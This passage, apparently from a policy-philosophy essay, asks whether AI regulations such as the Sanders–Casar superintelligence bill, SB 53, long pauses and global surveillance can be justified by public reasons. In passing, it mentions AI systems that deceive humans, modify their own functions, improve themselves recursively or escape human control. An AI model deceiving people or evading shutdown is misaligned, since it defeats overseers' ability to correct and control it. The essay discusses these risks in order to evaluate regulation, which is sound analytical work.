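None of this requires longtermism. Sanders talks about "the future of humanity", as longtermists do, but his complaint is that a few rich men are deciding it. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and one of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told Cappelletti that the present course would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". Even if he picked up the phrase from Bostrom's readers, the sponsors' case would be just as strong without his support.

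So every clause of the bill passes the third step. The comparison with other fields is harder, and it gives different results for different clauses.

Approval before deployment has many precedents. Regulators certify airliners before they carry passengers and license reactors before they run. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is an exaggeration, since most software reaches the public without a regulator's approval, but it is true of industries whose mistakes can kill many people.

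The bill's pause also has precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress kept reactors and their fuel in government hands, and it let private companies build reactors under licence only from 1954. But by 1946 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Cambridge's halt to DNA experiments is closer to the present case because the danger was unproven, but it was also much shorter. The bill's pause would last until the new department finished its rules, so it would become a ban if the department never finished them. The pause would be easier to justify if it had a deadline after which Congress had to vote again.

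The permanent ban's sponsors point out that its prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison suits a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, but it suits the other half of the definition less well, because a system could exceed human cognitive ability and still be safe. If researchers proved that people could always switch such a system off, supporters could still cite mass unemployment or the power it would give its owner. But if they said only that nothing should ever surpass human beings, they would be relying on a doctrine like Pope Leo's, which reasonable citizens may reject. Nobody has yet proved that people could always switch such a system off, and a later Congress could repeal the ban if somebody did, so for now the ban can be justified without that doctrine.

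The bill's most doubtful clause concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that they also include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

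The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the clause would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Other fields don't ban dangerous capacities outright. Aircraft makers fly prototypes under special permits before anyone has shown them to be safe, and laboratories keep plutonium and smallpox under strict control. Read literally, the clause would criminalize a safety researcher for keeping a deceptive model to study how it deceives. Preventing mass death is a good reason to require a license to possess such systems, but not a sufficient reason to ban them all under threat of prison.

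The clause on precursors has the same kind of fault as the clause on amateur football in the Sunday closing bill. But scripture would at least have supported the football clause, whereas nothing in the bundle supports the clause on precursors, and many transhumanists would hate it. A policy can therefore fail even if it doesn't come from the ideology that critics blame.

The case for doing nothing is no stronger when the sponsors' opponents appeal to a race. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Without its premise about national greatness, the remaining argument is the common defence, a public reason that Americans have accepted before. But when the United States raced to build an atomic bomb, it put the army in charge rather than letting private companies decide how much risk to take with a weapon they admitted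 they could not fully control. Casar's own hope for "medical breakthroughs" is a better reason to let most AI work continue, and he says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

### A thirty-year pause for a tenth of a point

In a 2003 article, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years.

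A 30-year government ban on advanced AI would be a milder policy than waiting 10 million years, which nobody is proposing, but it can rest on the same reasoning. If the government's own experts expected the ban to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, or about 270,000 for each year of the ban. If the delayed AI would have prevented even one in 200 of the world's 60 million yearly deaths, the ban would lose more lives than it saved.

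Advanced AI could plausibly do that much for medicine even if it did not end ageing. The government could then defend the ban only by counting people who might never exist. If those people are not counted, the remaining considerations weigh against the ban, and no aviation authority would ground a safer aircraft for 30 years for such a reason.

Whether a 30-year ban on advanced AI is legitimate depends on what its sponsors have reason to believe about the danger, not on its length. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and in 2011 they voted against bringing it back. Many experts thought this a mistake, but the decision was legitimate because the voters were judging their own safety, could change their minds, and had other ways to make electricity. A 30-year AI ban could be just as legitimate if its sponsors had good grounds to expect a larger effect. If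 it cut the risk by 5 percentage points, it would save 400 million lives on average, and AI would have to prevent more than a fifth of all deaths throughout the 30 years to outweigh that.

Ignoring the danger would also be hard to justify. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction spread over 30 years gives each person about a 1-in-30,000 chance of dying from it each year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal, as regulators usually apply it, limits the yearly chance that a reactor accident will kill someone living nearby soon afterwards to about 1 in 2 million. The AI risk in this example is more than 60 times higher. Nuclear engineers would take a risk that large seriously, but they would look for a less drastic remedy than closing the industry for a generation.

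### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the article that alarmed Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials such as glass, metal and a battery. Physics happens not to allow this, but nobody knew that before scientists investigated. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally.

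Bostrom's surveillance scheme, which would make everyone on Earth wear a recording device, does not seem to require extreme longtermism. The scheme is meant to prevent devastation, which he defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. That would be terrible for people alive today. If scientists discovered a way to build a devastating bomb at home, a citizen who had never thought about the far future might accept a great deal of surveillance.

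The scheme fails because nobody has made such a discovery. Without one, its supporters have to weigh a small or unknown chance of disaster against the certain loss of privacy for 8 billion people for as long as the system lasts. The obvious way to outweigh that loss is to count trillions of future lives, which means using the contested premise to make up for missing evidence.

Other fields offer no precedent either. Governments keep careful records of plutonium and of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but not of everyone who might want to misuse these materials. Rawls would also have required much more than benefits that outweigh the harms, because freedom of thought and association are basic liberties. Surveillance threatens them, since few people would speak freely with an official listening. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that a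 total surveillance system would create a risk of tyranny whatever its builders intended.

Goldstein and Salib draw a nearly opposite lesson from the same hypothesis. They argue that if ordinary people could get very destructive weapons, rulers would have more to fear from their citizens, and so more need of institutions that credibly promise those citizens a share of the wealth. This may be true of angry majorities, but it doesn't address the threat the recording devices are meant for, a lone fanatic who wants everyone dead.

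Inspecting large data centres is a much more modest kind of surveillance. A treaty that limited advanced AI would probably need such inspections. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting fuel to weapons. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", an idea most people would recognise from arms control.

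### Choosing the far future

Some longtermists have moved on from preventing disaster to asking how humanity should choose its future. Toby Ord and William MacAskill describe a "long reflection", a period in which people, safe from catastrophe, would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this before humanity fixes its values permanently or spreads to other stars.

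In 2026 MacAskill also proposed that society aim for "viatopia", a halfway state from which it could steer itself towards a wonderful outcome. A society in that state would have plenty of wealth and knowledge, a low risk of war and catastrophe, many options still open, and better ways of making decisions together.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-hearted" liberalism because the plans sound liberal in the abstract but could turn illiberal in practice. They argue against the long reflection on the grounds that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale radically changes how people live. A society that wanted 200 years to prepare for such changes would first have to stop them, which might mean banning AI development and the settlement of space. They add that if the long reflection is only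 the debate that free societies already have, it has been going on for centuries and its proponents are suggesting nothing new.

One could also build a superintelligent AI to do the reflecting, perhaps millions of years' worth in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what should happen if it reaches conclusions that most people reject. Forcing everyone to obey it would be illiberal, but if it took the liberal route of arguing its case in public like anybody else, it might persuade very few people.

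Goldstein and Salib's objection to viatopia depends on the threshold in MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and have a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. That strategy would be worth 10 per cent on average, while a liberal strategy would be certain to achieve 45 per cent. The liberal strategy is far better on average, but only the coup offers any chance of viatopia as MacAskill defines it. They say they are not sure which strategy MacAskill would recommend.

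MacAskill can easily answer that example. A threshold can be a good goal without implying that anyone should gamble everything on reaching it, and a person who wants the future to go well would take the 45 per cent. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that many of MacAskill's practical proposals, such as guarding against AI-enabled coups and giving citizens access to AI advisers, are liberal.

The best defense of the long reflection is that it requires people to postpone irreversible acts, and most growth is not irreversible in the relevant sense. People could cure diseases and get much richer for 200 years without claiming other solar systems or giving an AI permanent control of the government. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a precedent. It froze territorial claims to a continent, and a later protocol banned mining there, though any party can call a review after 2048. Liberal states signed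 both agreements, and their economies kept growing.

Goldstein and Salib have their own reasons to accept this reply. They defend democracy partly because it lets people correct mistakes, and argue that this ability becomes more valuable as bad policies become easier to entrench. Citizens can't correct irreversible decisions, so a liberal should want to delay some of them.

The reply works only for a narrow list of postponed acts. Few people want to live in Antarctica, but defying a ban on settling space might bring enormous rewards, so enforcing that ban for centuries could take a powerful world authority. Someone would also have to decide which acts count as irreversible and when the reflection was over. If an expert panel made the final decisions, citizens would live under the permanent veto that Gregory and Maheshwari feared. A treaty that states can renegotiate or leave would pass the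 test, because democrats of any philosophy can accept the aim of protecting later majorities' choices.

*Liberalism Forever* isn't neutral about the far future either. Goldstein and Salib judge institutions by how much value they produce over time, and strongly favour futures where beings are far more numerous and far richer than today. A citizen who thinks humanity should stay on Earth and live simply could reject that aim as firmly as she rejects viatopia.

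Letting AI successors replace humans is the policy that most clearly depends on a contested premise. The usual reason, which Hendrycks attributes to utilitarians in AI companies, is that machines might get more well-being than people from the same resources. Someone who doesn't already accept that people should give way to whatever is happier has no reason to consent, and no other law makes people hand over their country for that reason.

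AIs could come to outvote humans without anyone choosing that outcome. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI had a vote, AIs could soon outnumber human voters because they are easy to copy. Their makers could also tune their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only serve an owner and capping the total share of votes that other AIs can have. Giving every copy a vote would be impossible to justify to humans, although the cap would be awkward to justify to an AI that really was a person.

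### The verdicts

| Policy | Public reasons available | Contested premises needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Preventing mass casualties and large losses; informing the public | None | Passes |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Health, safety and fundamental rights | None, if officials read "society as a whole" narrowly | Passes |
| Sanders–Casar: pause, then federal approval | Preventing mass death and loss of control | None | Passes, more securely with a deadline for the rules |
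| Sanders–Casar: permanent ban | The same, plus jobs and concentrated power | None while nobody can prove control; perhaps a doctrine of human supremacy afterwards | Passes for now |
| Sanders–Casar: ban on precursors | Preventing mass death | None would help | Fails as written, because the burden is too broad |
| 30-year pause to cut risk by 0.1 points | About 8 million lives saved on average | Great weight on possible future people | Fails if AI would save more lives than the pause |
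| Recording everyone on Earth | Preventing devastation | Great weight on possible future people, unless a specific danger comes to light | Fails on present evidence |
| Long reflection by a treaty that states can leave | Keeping choices open for later majorities | None | Can pass |
| Long reflection under a permanent panel | The same, but the panel would defeat it | A belief that the value of the far future overrides self-government | Fails |
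| Replacing humans with AI | None that humans could be expected to accept | Total utilitarianism across species, or a similar view | Fails |
| Leaving developers to set their own limits | Liberty, cures, economic growth and defence | None for ordinary AI; for the most dangerous systems, a disputed assurance that they are safe | Passes for ordinary AI, doubtful for the most powerful |

### Legitimate and wise

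A law can pass the test and still achieve little. Under SB 53, a company could publish a weak safety plan and follow it, and it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. A domestic pause could be legitimate and still do harm if it moved the work to less careful developers abroad. Casar has heard this objection from people in the industry who want an international agreement first. They may be right, and a legislator should vote against a legitimate law if she expects it to make people less safe.

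Likewise, a bad clause can have a good aim. Eight million lives are worth saving, even if a 30-year pause is the wrong way to save them, and Bostrom was right that cheap weapons of mass destruction would be a terrible problem. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took roughly this view of the Sanders–Casar bill. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

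Sponsors can often preserve a bill's aim by redrafting it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A workable version would have to specify how much of the research an AI may do before its developer needs a licence, and let laboratories study systems that exceed that limit.
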